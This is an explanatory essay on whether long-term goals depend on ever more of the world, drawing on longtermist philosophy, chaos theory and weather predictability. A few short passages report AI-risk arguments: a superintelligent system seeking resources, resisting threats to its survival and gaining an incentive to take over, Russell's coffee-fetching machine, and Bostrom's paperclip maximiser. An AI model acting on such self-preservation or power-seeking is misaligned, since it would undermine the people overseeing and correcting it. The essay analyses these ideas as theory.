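# Washing out and attractor states: how much of the world does a long-term goal depend on?

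## The question and the terms it needs

Washing out and attractor states are two ideas about how the present affects the distant future. An event washes out when it loses its importance for the long run, either because its effects die away or because its possible good and bad effects balance. An attractor is a state that a system moves towards from many different starting points. For example, a pond becomes flat again after a stone of any size is dropped into it. Philosophers and writers on artificial intelligence use both ideas to argue about how much of the world a long-term goal depends on.

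### A week and a century

Take a shopkeeper who wants to stay solvent, that is, able to pay the bills as they fall due. Only a few events could prevent this within a week, such as a fire, a burglary, a frozen bank account or a supplier suddenly demanding cash. Even a week without any sales would often not make the shop insolvent. The JPMorgan Chase Institute's *Small business cash liquidity in 25 metro areas* estimated how long American small firms could keep paying their usual costs if money stopped coming in. Half had enough cash to last at least fifteen days. The Coleman Report's *Main Street Monday*, a trade newsletter, gives a more recent average of 18 days.

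If the shopkeeper and her heirs have a century, everything on the weekly list still matters, since a fire would still do harm in year sixty. The list also grows to include interest rates, the local bus route, whether any grandchild wants the job, fashions, inventions, epidemics and wars. Some of these can matter within a few years. Axios reported in 2026 that an above-average share of the American businesses started in 2022 had closed within three years, after rapid interest rate rises and inflation upset their owners' initial assumptions. The same report described small-business owners losing confidence after the energy shock from the war in Iran, far from most of their shops.

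Few businesses last. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 84.2 percent of the American retail establishments that opened in March 2013 were still operating a year later, and 41.7 percent after ten years. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) followed more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009 and found a half-life of about a decade, whatever the company's age. At that rate, roughly one company in a thousand would survive a century.

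These figures show that a long-term goal is harder to meet than a short-term one, which nobody disputes. If a company's risk of failing is the same every year, its chance of surviving falls steadily with the horizon, even if the same few dangers recur each year. The figures therefore don't settle whether the number of things that could decide the outcome keeps growing as the horizon lengthens, or whether most of those things stop mattering. There is a case for either answer. A longer horizon gives remote events time to affect the shop, but it also gives the shop time to recover, and it is hard to believe that a wet Saturday in year two still matters by year forty.

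Moral philosophers ask the question because they want to know whether the far future can guide action. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that in the most important decisions people face today, effects more than about a hundred years away matter most. That is useful advice only if someone choosing now can tell which option makes the far future better. But Schwitzgebel argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that nobody can justifiably believe that anything we can do now will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years from now.

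Writers on AI instead ask how much of the world an agent with long-term goals would try to influence. Greaves and MacAskill describe the common worry that a superintelligent system would seek resources and try to prevent threats to its survival, because both would help it achieve its aims, and would therefore have an incentive to take over.

### Three kinds of dependence

"How much does this goal depend on?" can mean at least three things. The literature has no settled names for them, so the names below were coined for this report.

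The *causal footprint* of a goal, or its outcome dependence, is everything in the world whose variation would change whether the goal succeeds. It does not depend on what anyone knows. For the goal of keeping a shop solvent, a wet Saturday changes the week's takings, but the weather that day is outside the footprint if the shop would stay solvent either way. *Foreseeable dependence* is the part of the footprint whose effect on the goal a planner can predict well enough to act on. *Reach of control* is the part of the world that a planner has reason to influence in order to meet the goal.

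The footprint can extend far beyond what anyone can foresee. Suppose a politician will start a war in sixty years that ruins the shop, and this politician's grandparents meet tonight because one of them missed a train. The missed train is in the shop's causal footprint, but no shopkeeper could find that out. Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, makes a related point about deliberate attempts to do good. An intervention's effect may last forever, but its predictability may fall so quickly with time that the benefit one can reasonably count on is finite, and perhaps smaller than that of something more immediate.

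People can also foresee a danger without being able to prevent it. In 2020 the NZ Herald carried a New York Times story about Japan's very old businesses, including Tanaka Iga Butsugu, which has made Buddhist religious goods in Kyoto since 885. Its president, Masaichi Tanaka, knows that the business is threatened by an ageing population, changing tastes, and builders who rarely leave space for a household shrine in new homes. He can adapt to these changes a little, but he can't reverse them.

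The story is mainly about Ichiwa, a shop that sells toasted rice cakes beside a Kyoto shrine. The family that runs it says it opened in the year 1000. It has since survived wars, plagues, natural disasters and the fall of empires, any of which could plausibly have closed it, so its causal footprint must be enormous. Yet the family has sought very little control. It sells one product, has turned down many chances to expand (most recently a request from Uber Eats) and raises its children to believe that someone has to carry on.

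Other old Japanese firms tend to hold large reserves of cash. In a 2020 survey of companies at least a century old, more than a quarter told the business scholar Toshio Goto that they had enough to operate for two years or longer. A reserve like that is useful whichever disaster comes. The owner doesn't need to predict or prevent the epidemic, because the money lets her business survive many kinds of temporary interruption.

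Examples like this can mislead because they are all survivors. Japan has more than 33,000 businesses over a hundred years old, but the story gives no count of the equally cautious ones that failed. Ichiwa does show that something can have a very wide footprint and a very small reach of control. It doesn't follow that a small reach was the best policy, or that a planner with much more power than a family of rice-cake sellers would settle for it.

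### States, attractors and basins

People who think most entries drop off the list often borrow terms from dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things change over time under fixed rules.

A marble released anywhere on the side of a smooth bowl rolls back and forth, loses energy to friction, and comes to rest at the bottom. Its *state* at a given moment is the set of numbers that, together with the rules governing its motion, determines what happens next. For the marble, these are its position and velocity. Its *state space* is the set of all the states it could be in, and its *trajectory* is the path it follows through that space. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) defines an *attractor* as a value, or set of values, onto which trajectories converge. Here the attractor is the state of rest at the bottom of the bowl. Once the marble is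 there, nobody can tell by looking at it where it started.

Without friction, the marble would roll forever, and the height it reached on each swing would always reflect how it started. But a system can converge without coming to rest. After a nudge, a pendulum clock returns to its regular swing, and on some attractors the motion never repeats.

If the marble is on a landscape with two valleys and a ridge between them, each valley floor is an attractor, and the starting states that lead to it are its *basin of attraction*. The term comes from hydrology, where a river basin is the land whose rainfall ends up in a particular body of water (Daza, Wagemakers and Sanjuán, 2024, *Multistability and unpredictability*). If you release the marble gently, low on the left-hand slope, it ends in the left valley even if you tap it lightly on the way down. But if the marble is on top of the ridge, the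 same tap determines which valley it ends in.

Starts far from the ridge can also be delicate if the marble is fast, because it may cross the ridge several times before it settles. Oldham and Weigert (2016), in *Friction causing unpredictability*, studied a simplified version in which a particle travels between two walls, with a thin barrier halfway, and loses a fixed share of its speed at each bounce. If the particle keeps nine tenths of its speed at each bounce and sets off to the right at 1.05 times the speed it needs to clear the barrier, it has 0.945 times that speed after one bounce, which is too slow to cross, so it stays on the right. If it sets off at 1.2 times the speed it needs, it still has 1.08 after the first bounce, so it crosses, hits the left wall, drops to 0.972 and stays on the left.

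As the starting speed increases further, the side where the particle ends up keeps alternating, in bands that are narrower when friction is weaker. If the particle keeps 99 percent of its speed at each bounce, an uncertainty of slightly more than one percent in the starting speed means it could end up on either side. Even with only two possible endings, a tiny difference at the start can determine which one occurs.

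These terms apply to shops and civilisations only by analogy, because nobody has written down even a shop's state space or the rules by which it changes. Closure resembles a valley floor in that many different histories lead to it and few shops reopen. Reasoning from a model to the world requires what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the faithful model assumption, that the possibilities in the model match those in the real thing. We can check this for a marble, but we need an argument for it when the subject is the long run of history. Even Greaves and MacAskill, who rely on persistent states (conditions that would last extremely long once the world was in them), treat it as an empirical question whether present choices can affect which one we get.

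### Fading and cancellation

An event can wash out in two quite different ways, and to tell them apart we need to distinguish two ways of judging a choice. We can judge it *ex post*, by what actually follows, or *ex ante*, by what one could have expected beforehand. A shopkeeper who buys fire insurance and never has a fire has wasted the premium ex post, though she may well have chosen correctly ex ante.

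The usual ex ante measure is *expected value*, the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving $5,000 has an expected value of $500.

*Fading* means that the actual difference an event makes shrinks with time. If you tap a marble resting in a bowl, a minute later it is back where it started. *Cancellation* means that the difference persists, and may even grow, but its possible good and bad effects balance in expectation. A shopkeeper who closes five minutes late puts a customer on a later bus, and different people may be born centuries from now as a result. But the shopkeeper has no reason to think they will be better or worse than the people who would otherwise have been born.

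Greaves and MacAskill use a similar example, choosing whether or where to go shopping on a given day. They agree with earlier writers that even such a trivial choice will almost certainly have highly significant consequences ex post, largely because it affects which people come to exist. But they think these consequences plausibly cancel out when one compares the expected value of the options. They therefore call washing out false as an ex post claim and take it seriously only as an ex ante one. The philosopher David Thorstad also means the ex ante claim. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper on the scope of longtermism explains that a chance of doing enormous good hardly recommends an act that might equally well do enormous harm.

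Possible good and bad effects cancel only if they actually balance, though, and being very unsure about them doesn't mean that they do. The owner who replaces old wiring can't say whether the shop will ever burn down, but she has good reason to think that new wiring makes a fire less likely. Greaves and MacAskill make a similar point about funding AI safety research. They say the uncertainty is severe, but that it would be too pessimistic to think such work is as likely to backfire as to succeed.

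Fading and cancellation also act on different kinds of dependence. Cancellation reduces foreseeable dependence but leaves an event in the causal footprint, because the outcome may still really depend on it. Proving that the long-run effects of small events cancel therefore doesn't prove that the long run depends on less. Fading can remove an event from the footprint altogether, if the event's effects die away before they can affect the outcome. For example, the effects of a slow month fade for a shop with two years' cash in the bank, but a shop with two weeks' cash can close for good before they do.

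## The case that dependence widens with time

A wet Saturday drops out of the shop's causal footprint if the shop recovers and the rest of the world carries on as it would have. But the rain also kept some people at home and sent others to a different café, and their week went slightly differently as a result. The *widening argument* starts from this kind of spread, and its conclusion is that a goal's causal footprint grows with its time horizon. In its strongest form it has five premises:

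1. Influences spread through contact. An event changes the things and people next to it, and these change what is next to them.
2. Small differences grow. In many of the systems that an influence reaches, two nearly identical states develop into very different ones.
3. Other agents react. People, firms and governments respond to what they notice, and a response can be out of all proportion to what prompted it.
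4. A longer horizon leaves more time for contact, growth and reaction.
5. The resulting differences include differences in whatever the goal is about.

If all five premises are true, then the further in the future a goal is, the more of today's world can affect whether it succeeds. There is good evidence that influences spread and grow, most of it from the philosophy of everyday acts and the science of weather. People rarely state the last premise, although the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

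### Who gets born

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves imagines pausing on the way home to help an old lady across the road. Both people then reach the rest of their route at different times than they would have, so they speed up or delay other travellers by a few seconds. Those travellers affect others in turn, and different people meet by chance. Some of these people were going to conceive a child that day. A change of even a few seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so the parents have a different child.

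Everything this child does that the other child would not have done now depends on the pause at the kerb. The child will also delay other people and may have children, so Greaves expects the number of altered identities to rise with each generation. The original act doesn't have to be kind or directly involve anyone else. *The Cluelessness Objection* traces the same chain from someone's choice whether to drive on a particular day.

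The mechanism is powerful because conception amplifies small changes, so that a delay of a few seconds produces a different person. No process then restores the child who would have been born, in the way that friction returns a tapped marble to the bottom of its bowl. For this reason Greaves rejects the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's suggestion that remote consequences die away like the furthest ripples on a pond. She thinks such effects cancel in expectation, but that does not make the footprint any narrower.

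In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman told a historical version, which Shiller quotes in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*. A hundred years before the birth of Jesus, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit called Richard kills everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Hitler's millions of victims died partly because Richard spared her.

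Lenman argued against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, he reasoned that we can foresee only a tiny part of an act's consequences, so a consequentialist could hardly ever tell whether the act was right.

Angie's story applies to many of her contemporaries. The number of places in a family tree doubles with each generation, so a hundred generations back there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Far fewer people were alive then, so the same people must fill many places each. Shiller infers that most people of Angie's time who have any twentieth-century descendants are ancestors of Hitler. If nobody could have had different parents, as Shiller also assumes, then Hitler could exist only if every one of those ancestors survived and had a child with the right partner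 at the right moment. If a goal depends on one particular person being alive in two thousand years, its footprint therefore includes when and with whom a large part of today's population has children.

### How fast small errors grow

Weather scientists can measure how fast small differences grow. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz theorized that the atmosphere is chaotic, meaning that nearly identical states move apart exponentially until they are as different as the weather on two days picked at random. In 1963 he mentioned a colleague's remark that, if the theory were right, one flap of a seagull's wings could alter the weather forever (Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years* describes how a butterfly later replaced the gull).

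While the difference is still small, it follows the formula

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt)

where δ₀ is the difference at the start, δ(t) is the difference after a time t, and λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*, the rate at which differences grow. If λ is positive, they grow exponentially. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *HealDA*, a study of AI weather forecasting, use a version of this formula and put the growth of forecast errors at roughly a doubling every day. That makes λ about 0.69 per day.

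Suppose a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.1 degrees, the error doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 6.4 degrees. That takes six doublings, so the forecast lasts six days. With instruments ten times as precise, the error starts at 0.01 degrees and the forecast lasts about 9.3 days. Each further tenfold improvement would add only another 3.3 days. To forecast a year ahead, the original error of 0.1 degrees would have to shrink by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁸.

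The real limit may be stricter. In *Predictability*, Lorenz (1972) estimated that small errors in the large features of the weather double in about three days. If those were the only errors, better observations might let forecasters predict the weather several weeks ahead. But errors in fine features, such as the positions of individual clouds, double in hours or less, and after a day or so they produce errors in the large features too. Halving the errors in the fine features would therefore extend the forecast by hours at most.

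*A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* explains Lorenz's proposal that a flow can be predicted only a finite time ahead if errors spread from small scales to larger ones and double faster at smaller scales. For example, if one improvement in the observations extended the forecast by three days, and each later improvement added half as much as the one before, even infinitely many improvements would add only six days in total.

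Meteorologists have usually put the limit of weather forecasting at about two weeks, which may be too low. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports that forecasts of past weather kept some skill for at least 33 days when machine learning adjusted their starting conditions to reduce the error. The gains were smaller when a different weather model used the same adjusted conditions, so part of the improvement probably came from compensating for the first model's biases. Forecasters also can't make adjustments like these in advance, because the adjustments depend on knowing how the weather turned out.

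Wherever the limit lies, exponential growth has opposite effects on two senses of dependence. It widens the causal footprint, because a gull can affect the weather a year later, but it narrows foreseeable dependence, because nobody can predict what that effect will be.

The premise that influences spread through contact may not always hold, though. Lorenz left the question about the butterfly open. He mentioned a then-unconfirmed hypothesis that its influence would spread in turbulent air but not in calm air. He also thought an error might travel thousands of miles within one hemisphere and still be unable to cross the equator. This matters less for human affairs, since a delayed passenger can cross the equator by plane.

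In Schwitzgebel's version, raising your hand changes the paths of many particles, which change the paths of others, and so on without end. If the universe also lasts forever and chance fluctuations eventually produce new galaxies, then one day a photon that your hand indirectly displaced will trigger a future astronomer's instrument and change her career. Another will give a diplomat cancer, and the resulting shift in power will lead to a terrible war.

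The raised-hand argument rests on a disputed cosmology and requires an extremely long time. A goal set for a particular date, even a remote one, depends only on influences that arrive before that date. The argument therefore adds little to the case about shops or civilisations, where small events can already have wide effects within a generation by changing who is conceived and what the weather does.

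### Coffee and apples

Writers on AI tend to start instead with what an agent wants and ask what could get in its way. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, define *broadly-scoped goals* as goals covering long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks, or unprecedented situations. They expect advanced AI systems to acquire some goals of this kind, partly because a goal can be simpler to represent without a restriction. For example, "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions until a particular moment".

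Their example of a narrow goal is fetching coffee. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", so even a coffee-fetching machine has a reason to survive. But it needs to survive only until it has fetched the coffee. If that takes five minutes, a power cut next month is irrelevant. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues more generally that an agent whose goal extends into the future usually has a reason to still be around then. The further the goal extends, the more threats to the agent's survival become relevant.

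A more extreme example from online discussions of AI involves an apple. If you are holding an apple and want to bite it now, very little could stop you. To bite the same apple in a trillion years, you would have to preserve both it and yourself through natural disasters, competition and decay. You would also have to decide what still counts as the same apple, or as you. People usually use this example to explain why an agent with such a distant goal would seek enormous resources, but that is a claim about the agent's reach of control and needs a separate argument.

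The examples make a persuasive case that the list of possible dangers gets longer, but they are less clear about why. Ngo and colleagues' definition combines duration with scale, variety and novelty, and a goal can rank high on one of these and low on another. Wanting a particular clock to be ticking in a thousand years is a very long-term goal about a single object, while a plan to win a national election next month involves millions of people. The goal in the apple example is also unusually specific, since it requires this eater to bite this apple. The goal "somebody somewhere is eating fruit" would have the same deadline but would be much harder for any single event to upset.

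### Weather and climate

The evidence so far shows that details diverge. After enough time, different people are alive, different clouds are overhead and every particle is somewhere else. The evidence doesn't yet show that the quantity a goal is about also diverges, and the science behind the butterfly effect gives the clearest reason to doubt that it does.

Lorenz began the 1972 talk by pointing out that a butterfly that can cause a tornado can equally well prevent one. He proposed that over the years tiny disturbances don't change how often tornadoes occur, and at most change the order in which weather events happen. He added that a week's average temperature or total rainfall may be predictable further ahead than the daily pattern.

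Suppose a farmer wants no tornado to hit her barn on a particular afternoon forty years from now, and an insurer wants the yearly number of tornadoes over the next forty years to stay close to its historical average. Both goals have a forty-year horizon. If Lorenz was right about the atmosphere, the farmer's goal depends on details as small as whether a butterfly flaps its wings. But he also proposed that such details have little effect on how often tornadoes occur, in which case the insurer's goal hardly depends on them.

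Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, described weather as the complete state of the atmosphere at an instant, and climate as the statistics of many such states over a long period. He gave the example of asking how doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would change the climate. You can ask this without knowing the order in which storms will arrive.

Shiller makes a similar distinction for human history. You can divide the possible futures finely, by the position of every grain of dust, or coarsely, by whether democracy flourishes in Australia. Shiller measures how much an act matters on a given division by adding up the sizes of the changes in each possibility's probability and halving the total, which gives the shift. If a way of tossing a coin raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.6, the probabilities of heads and tails each change by 0.1, so the total is 0.2 and the shift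 is 0.1. Putting a cold drink down without a coaster might eventually move billions of tons of dust and still produce almost no shift on any division by political outcome.

Lenman's argument requires both that everyday acts change who will exist and that a different set of people would make for a very different society. Greaves's example of pausing at the kerb supports only the first claim. A generation of entirely different people might still borrow money, grow old and buy umbrellas at much the same rates. One reply in the MIT notes is that the Holocaust might have happened even without Hitler. We can't test this, but a change in who exists doesn't by itself settle whether history would have gone very differently.

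Even complete divergence can also leave the outcome of a yes-or-no goal unchanged. Suppose that changing one event today makes a company's survival an independent draw at the same odds. If the company's chance of surviving to a given horizon is p, the change reverses the outcome with probability 2p(1 − p). Daepp and colleagues found a half-life of about ten years for listed companies, so at that horizon p is one half and the change has an even chance of reversing the outcome. After a century, p is about one in a thousand and the chance of a reversal is roughly 0.2 percent, because the company would almost certainly have closed either way.

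On this measure, dependence on a single event increases for ten years and then declines, contrary to the widening argument. But the measure compares the event with only one alternative. If the event could have gone in a thousand other ways, each leading to a fresh draw, the chance that at least one of them would have saved the company is nearly two in three. The width of the footprint therefore depends partly on how many alternatives we count.

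### When averages diverge too

Small events may affect even coarse features of the world, such as climate. Lorenz argued that the climate, like the weather, isn't predictable indefinitely, because averaging an irregular series doesn't make it regular. He thought it conceivable that we could predict yearly averages two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead but not a hundred. He also described systems with two or more possible climates, where chance may decide which of them prevails forever. He didn't know whether the Earth was such a system. If it is, an event as small as a gull flapping its wings could in principle decide which climate prevails.

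As effects accumulate, they can also make more difference to a goal about a total and less to a goal about an average. Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to argue that the actual good and bad effects of an act are very unlikely to add up to nearly nothing. If each effect independently adds or subtracts one unit with equal probability, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of the number of effects. The total is typically about 8 units after 100 effects and about 80 after 10,000, while the average per effect falls from about 0.08 to 0.008.

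People can also easily mistake a coarse quantity that is easier to forecast without small events for one that small events don't affect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, studied a toy atmosphere in which 8 slow, large-scale variables interact with 256 fast, small-scale ones. In the toy atmosphere itself, errors in the slow variables grow about as fast as errors in the fast ones. They then trained a neural network on the slow variables alone, sampled at wide intervals. Errors in its forecasts grew about eight times more slowly, and it forecast the slow variables better than a network trained on the complete data.

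The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, a set of AI models of the real atmosphere. The version that moves forward a day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, against 2.0 days for the version that moves an hour at a time. In the toy atmosphere, leaving out the small scales let the network forecast further ahead, but those scales still affected the large ones just as much.

### Goals about details

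A defender of the widening argument can accept the distinction between weather and climate and reply that many goals are about weather. People want their own grandchildren to do well, and would not be consoled if an equal number of other people's grandchildren did well instead. The old lady's few seconds at the kerb can decide whether a given grandchild ever exists. Similarly, the farmer wants her own barn to stand. Goals like these are about particular details, so when the details diverge, what the goal is about diverges too, and the last premise of the argument holds.

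Some goals that sound coarse depend on small details when the outcome is close to a threshold. A shop's solvency depends on its total cash, but if the shop has forty dollars left and a bill due on Monday, staying solvent may depend on whether one customer bought an umbrella on Saturday.

Other goals have no threshold. One of Bostrom's examples is an artificial mind that wants as many paperclips as possible in the whole region of space and time it could ever affect. It would not care which factory made a given paperclip, but extra paperclips never stop counting, so every event that changes the final total by even one affects how well it does. Its footprint is about as wide as possible, although almost everything in it matters very little.

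## The case that effects fade or cancel

People who reject the widening argument mostly accept that small events keep making a difference for ever, but deny that the difference stays large or predictable enough to matter. Philosophers have defended versions of this view for more than a century, though two of the best-known early statements of it are very tentative.

### A hundred years hence

In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) asked how anyone could know that one action is even probably better than another. He admitted that what we do now might affect the universe for all time, and that nobody can calculate those effects more than a few centuries ahead. Choosing the action with the better near-term effects is therefore rational only if later effects are unlikely to make it the worse choice.

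Moore suggested why a reversal might be unlikely. As time passes, events depend more and more on circumstances that are the same whichever action we took. An action first makes a prominent change in a small area, and later makes only "trifling modifications spread over a very wide area". Most things that are very good or very bad are of the prominent kind, so in most cases "it will be all the same a hundred years hence", at least for anything very good or bad.

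This resembles Lorenz's proposal about tornadoes. Moore accepted that the details of the world might differ for ever, but denied that the differences add up to much. He didn't think he had proved this, but hoped someone might by studying how time neutralises the effects of particular events. Without such a proof, he said, we have no rational ground for calling any action even probably right. The argument also has a gap, because small changes over a wide area can add up to a large total. For example, a change worth one cent to each of a billion people is worth ten million dollars altogether.

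In *Utilitarianism for and against*, Smart (1973) wrote that remote consequences "approximate rapidly to zero like the furthermost ripples on a pond". Greaves objected that conception amplifies small changes and nothing reverses them. Smart himself had considered a case about descendants in which the consequences don't shrink at all. If Adam and Eve are deciding whether to have a child, they are choosing between endless generations and none.

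He thought ordinary parents could still ignore what happens thousands of years from now, partly because ecological forces will determine the size of the future population, so if a couple has no remote descendants, other people will have more. This is fading, because the population returns to the size it would have been, though with different people in it. He also saw no reason to think one couple's descendants would be happier than another's, which is cancellation. A few pages later he assumed that remote results either become negligible or cancel out, without saying which. Smart didn't know how to prove the ripples postulate either, though he found it "plausible enough".

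### The washing-out hypothesis

Greaves and MacAskill make the idea more exact by comparing how good the world would be, in expectation, at a given future moment if you took one action now rather than another. According to the *washing-out hypothesis*, this expected difference decays with time from the point of action, fast enough that near-future effects tend to contribute most to an action's expected value.

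How fast effects fade matters as much as whether they fade. If the expected benefit of an action halves every ten years, only about a thousandth of the total arrives after the first century. If it halves every thousand years, about 93 percent does. The effects fade in both cases, but the washing-out hypothesis is true only in the first.

Since Greaves and MacAskill reject the ex post version of the washing-out hypothesis, it is only about expected differences. Even if it is true, it reduces how much of the world a goal foreseeably depends on, but just as much of the world may still causally affect the goal.

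In *Consequentialism and the Unforeseeable Future*, Norcross (1990) gives an example that separates the two. A dictator lets you decide whether a prisoner, Smith, lives or dies. An official then tosses a coin, and you will never learn the result. Another prisoner, Jones, shares Smith's fate if the coin lands heads and gets the opposite fate if it lands tails. Sparing Smith saves one and a half lives in expectation, and condemning him saves half a life, so you should obviously spare him.

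If there is also a third prisoner, Wilson, whose fate depends on your decision through another coin, sparing Smith saves two lives in expectation and condemning him saves one. There is a one-in-four chance that both coins land tails, in which case sparing Smith means two people die instead of one. That doesn't make the choice any harder, and Norcross thinks it would be just as clear with seven million other prisoners.

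If each of the seven million has a separate coin, your decision typically changes the number of deaths by about two thousand. Sparing Smith increases deaths nearly half the time, but in expectation it still saves exactly one life. If the goal is to minimize deaths, every coin is in the causal footprint, but you can foresee only what happens to Smith.

Norcross used the example to argue that utilitarians don't need Smart's postulate, which he saw no good reason to believe. They can accept that the unforeseeable effects of an action may be far larger than the foreseeable ones, and still choose by the foreseeable ones. But the example assumes fair coins, and in real cases someone has to argue that the odds are even.

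### Two ways for the far future to count for little

Greaves and MacAskill accept the washing-out hypothesis for some decisions but reject it for a society deciding how to spend its money, mainly because they think we can influence which of several long-lasting conditions the world ends up in. Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, thinks long-term effects outweigh short-term ones much less often than Greaves and MacAskill suppose, and gives two reasons why they often don't.

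He calls one of them *rapid diminution*. Very large long-term effects are usually less likely than small ones, and if their probability falls faster than their size grows, they add little to an action's expected value. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving ten lives, which is worth 0.1 lives in expectation. If effects ten times as large are a hundred times less likely, the chance of saving a hundred lives adds only 0.01, and the chance of saving a thousand adds 0.001. But if effects ten times as large are only five times less likely, those chances add 0.2 and 0.4, and the largest effect accounts for most of the total.

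Thorstad illustrates the fast case with a normal distribution, or bell curve. Suppose the curve for an action's long-term value is centred on zero, with a standard deviation (a measure of its width) of ten lives saved. The chance of an effect larger than fifty lives is then less than one in a million, and astronomically large effects contribute practically nothing to the expected value.

The example is less helpful than it looks, because a bell curve centred on zero has an expected value of zero however wide it is. Thin tails change the answer only when the curve is off-centre. Thorstad also doesn't claim that a bell curve is always the right model. His evidence for rapid diminution is that economists and historians have looked for effects that last for generations and found surprisingly few.

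If he is right about that, rapid diminution limits what our actions do as well as what we can expect of them, and so would narrow the causal footprint of any goal that concerns the overall value of the future. Thorstad concedes that even mundane actions may change who is born but, like Shiller, doubts that this has much effect on which valuable or terrible futures come about.

The other mechanism is cancellation, the only one Thorstad calls "washing out." A driver might crash into the future founder of a world government, but might equally crash into her chief opponent. When the probabilities of long-term effects are nearly symmetric around zero, the good and bad effects largely cancel in the expected value.

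He expects this symmetry for two reasons. The first is *evidential paucity*. Many Bayesians, who use Bayes's theorem to revise probabilities in light of evidence, think that someone who knows nothing about an action's long-term value should start with probabilities that are symmetric around zero. Evidence can shift these probabilities, but we usually have little evidence about the far future, and what we have is weak, so they stay close to where they started.

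The other ground is *forecasting pessimism*, the view that the far-future value of our actions is often very hard to predict even when we have some evidence. Thorstad writes that the Roman sacking of Carthage certainly had a major impact on the present, but that it is still very hard to say whether the impact was good or bad. If forecasts are this unreliable, a forecast that points firmly in one direction should change our beliefs only a little.

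A formula that Thorstad borrows from economics shows how little. Suppose you begin with a bell curve centred on zero, and then receive a forecast whose errors also follow a bell curve. You should multiply the forecast by

D = 1 / (1 + noise variance / prior variance)

where variance is the square of the standard deviation. If your initial curve has a standard deviation of ten lives and the forecast's errors have a standard deviation of thirty, the variances are 100 and 900, so D is one tenth. A forecast that the action will save 100 lives should then lead you to expect ten.

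Thorstad gives several reasons to think long-range forecasting errors are large. Studies of forecasts made twenty or thirty years ahead show mixed results, and he knows of no studies covering centuries outside narrow scientific fields. Few professional forecasters are willing to predict that far ahead. Overall value is also harder to predict than any single quantity. We can estimate how many malaria deaths a programme of free bednets will prevent, but the nets also affect population, economic growth and government services.

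Thorstad's own example of an exception is the search for dangerous asteroids that the US Congress began funding in the 1990s. It has mapped about 95 percent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, at a cost of about $70 million. If a large asteroid could end humanity and a warning would help people survive it, no equally likely harm seems to cancel the benefits of looking. But some people worry that the technology for deflecting asteroids could be more dangerous than the asteroids.

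### When the reasons don't balance

Good and bad possibilities cancel only if we have a reason to treat them as equally likely. Greaves thinks we have one for trivial acts. Helping an old lady across the road could lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but we can tell a precisely matching story about not helping her, and nothing favours either story.

Giving the two stories equal probability relies on a *principle of indifference*, and many philosophers distrust such principles. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, it is unclear whether the probability that it is red is one half, because it is either red or not red, or one divided by the number of colours. Greaves replies that puzzles like this refute only a completely general principle. Statisticians who interpret medical trials also commonly start from some version of indifference, and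 the matching stories about the old lady come in natural pairs in a way that colours don't.

Other decisions have no such pairs. Greaves calls our situation *complex cluelessness* when we have some reasons to think that one option's unforeseeable consequences will tend to be better than another's, other reasons to think that they will tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her main example is a donation for bednets. When she wrote, the standard calculation counted only the malaria deaths that the nets prevent among children under five. But if those children live, the population is larger for decades, they may have children of their own, and lower child mortality changes how many children other parents have. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and in either direction the effect could be larger than the benefit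 to the children themselves.

These arguments aren't symmetrical, so they give us no reason to set the two probabilities equal. If two options were exactly balanced, any small improvement to one would settle the choice. But if you are torn over whether saving lives will overpopulate a country, you will still be torn if bed nets become one percent cheaper.

Greaves explores the idea that someone in this position should use many sets of probabilities instead of one. Suppose the direct benefit of a donation is worth 1, and its expected long-run effect is anywhere between −10 and +10, depending on which reasonable set of probabilities you use. The total is then between −9 and +11. The most permissive rule she considers allows an act unless some alternative is better on every reasonable set of probabilities, so you may donate or not. If the long-run effects had cancelled, the total would have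 been 1, and donating would have been better.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

A related objection, *unawareness*, is that some of the possibilities that matter most may not have occurred to us. When chemists introduced CFC refrigerants around 1930 as a safe replacement for toxic gases, nobody had considered that they might damage the ozone layer. Someone considering a new technology today can suspect that they have missed a possible harm without knowing what it is.

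The missing harms and benefits need not balance, because there are reasons to expect a bias in each direction and the two biases may differ in strength. Perhaps the unforeseen effects of new technology have more often been bad than good, which suggests caution. But people may also find it easier to think of objections to acting than objections to doing nothing, in which case the considerations they miss would tend to favour acting.

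One reply is to treat unawareness as ordinary uncertainty. You add a catch-all possibility, "something I haven't thought of", and give it a probability and a value like any other. This works formally, but someone still has to choose the value. Past surprises might help, as they do for an engineer who budgets for unexpected costs, but we have hardly any to learn from for effects thousands of years away. Choosing zero would assume the symmetry that is in dispute.

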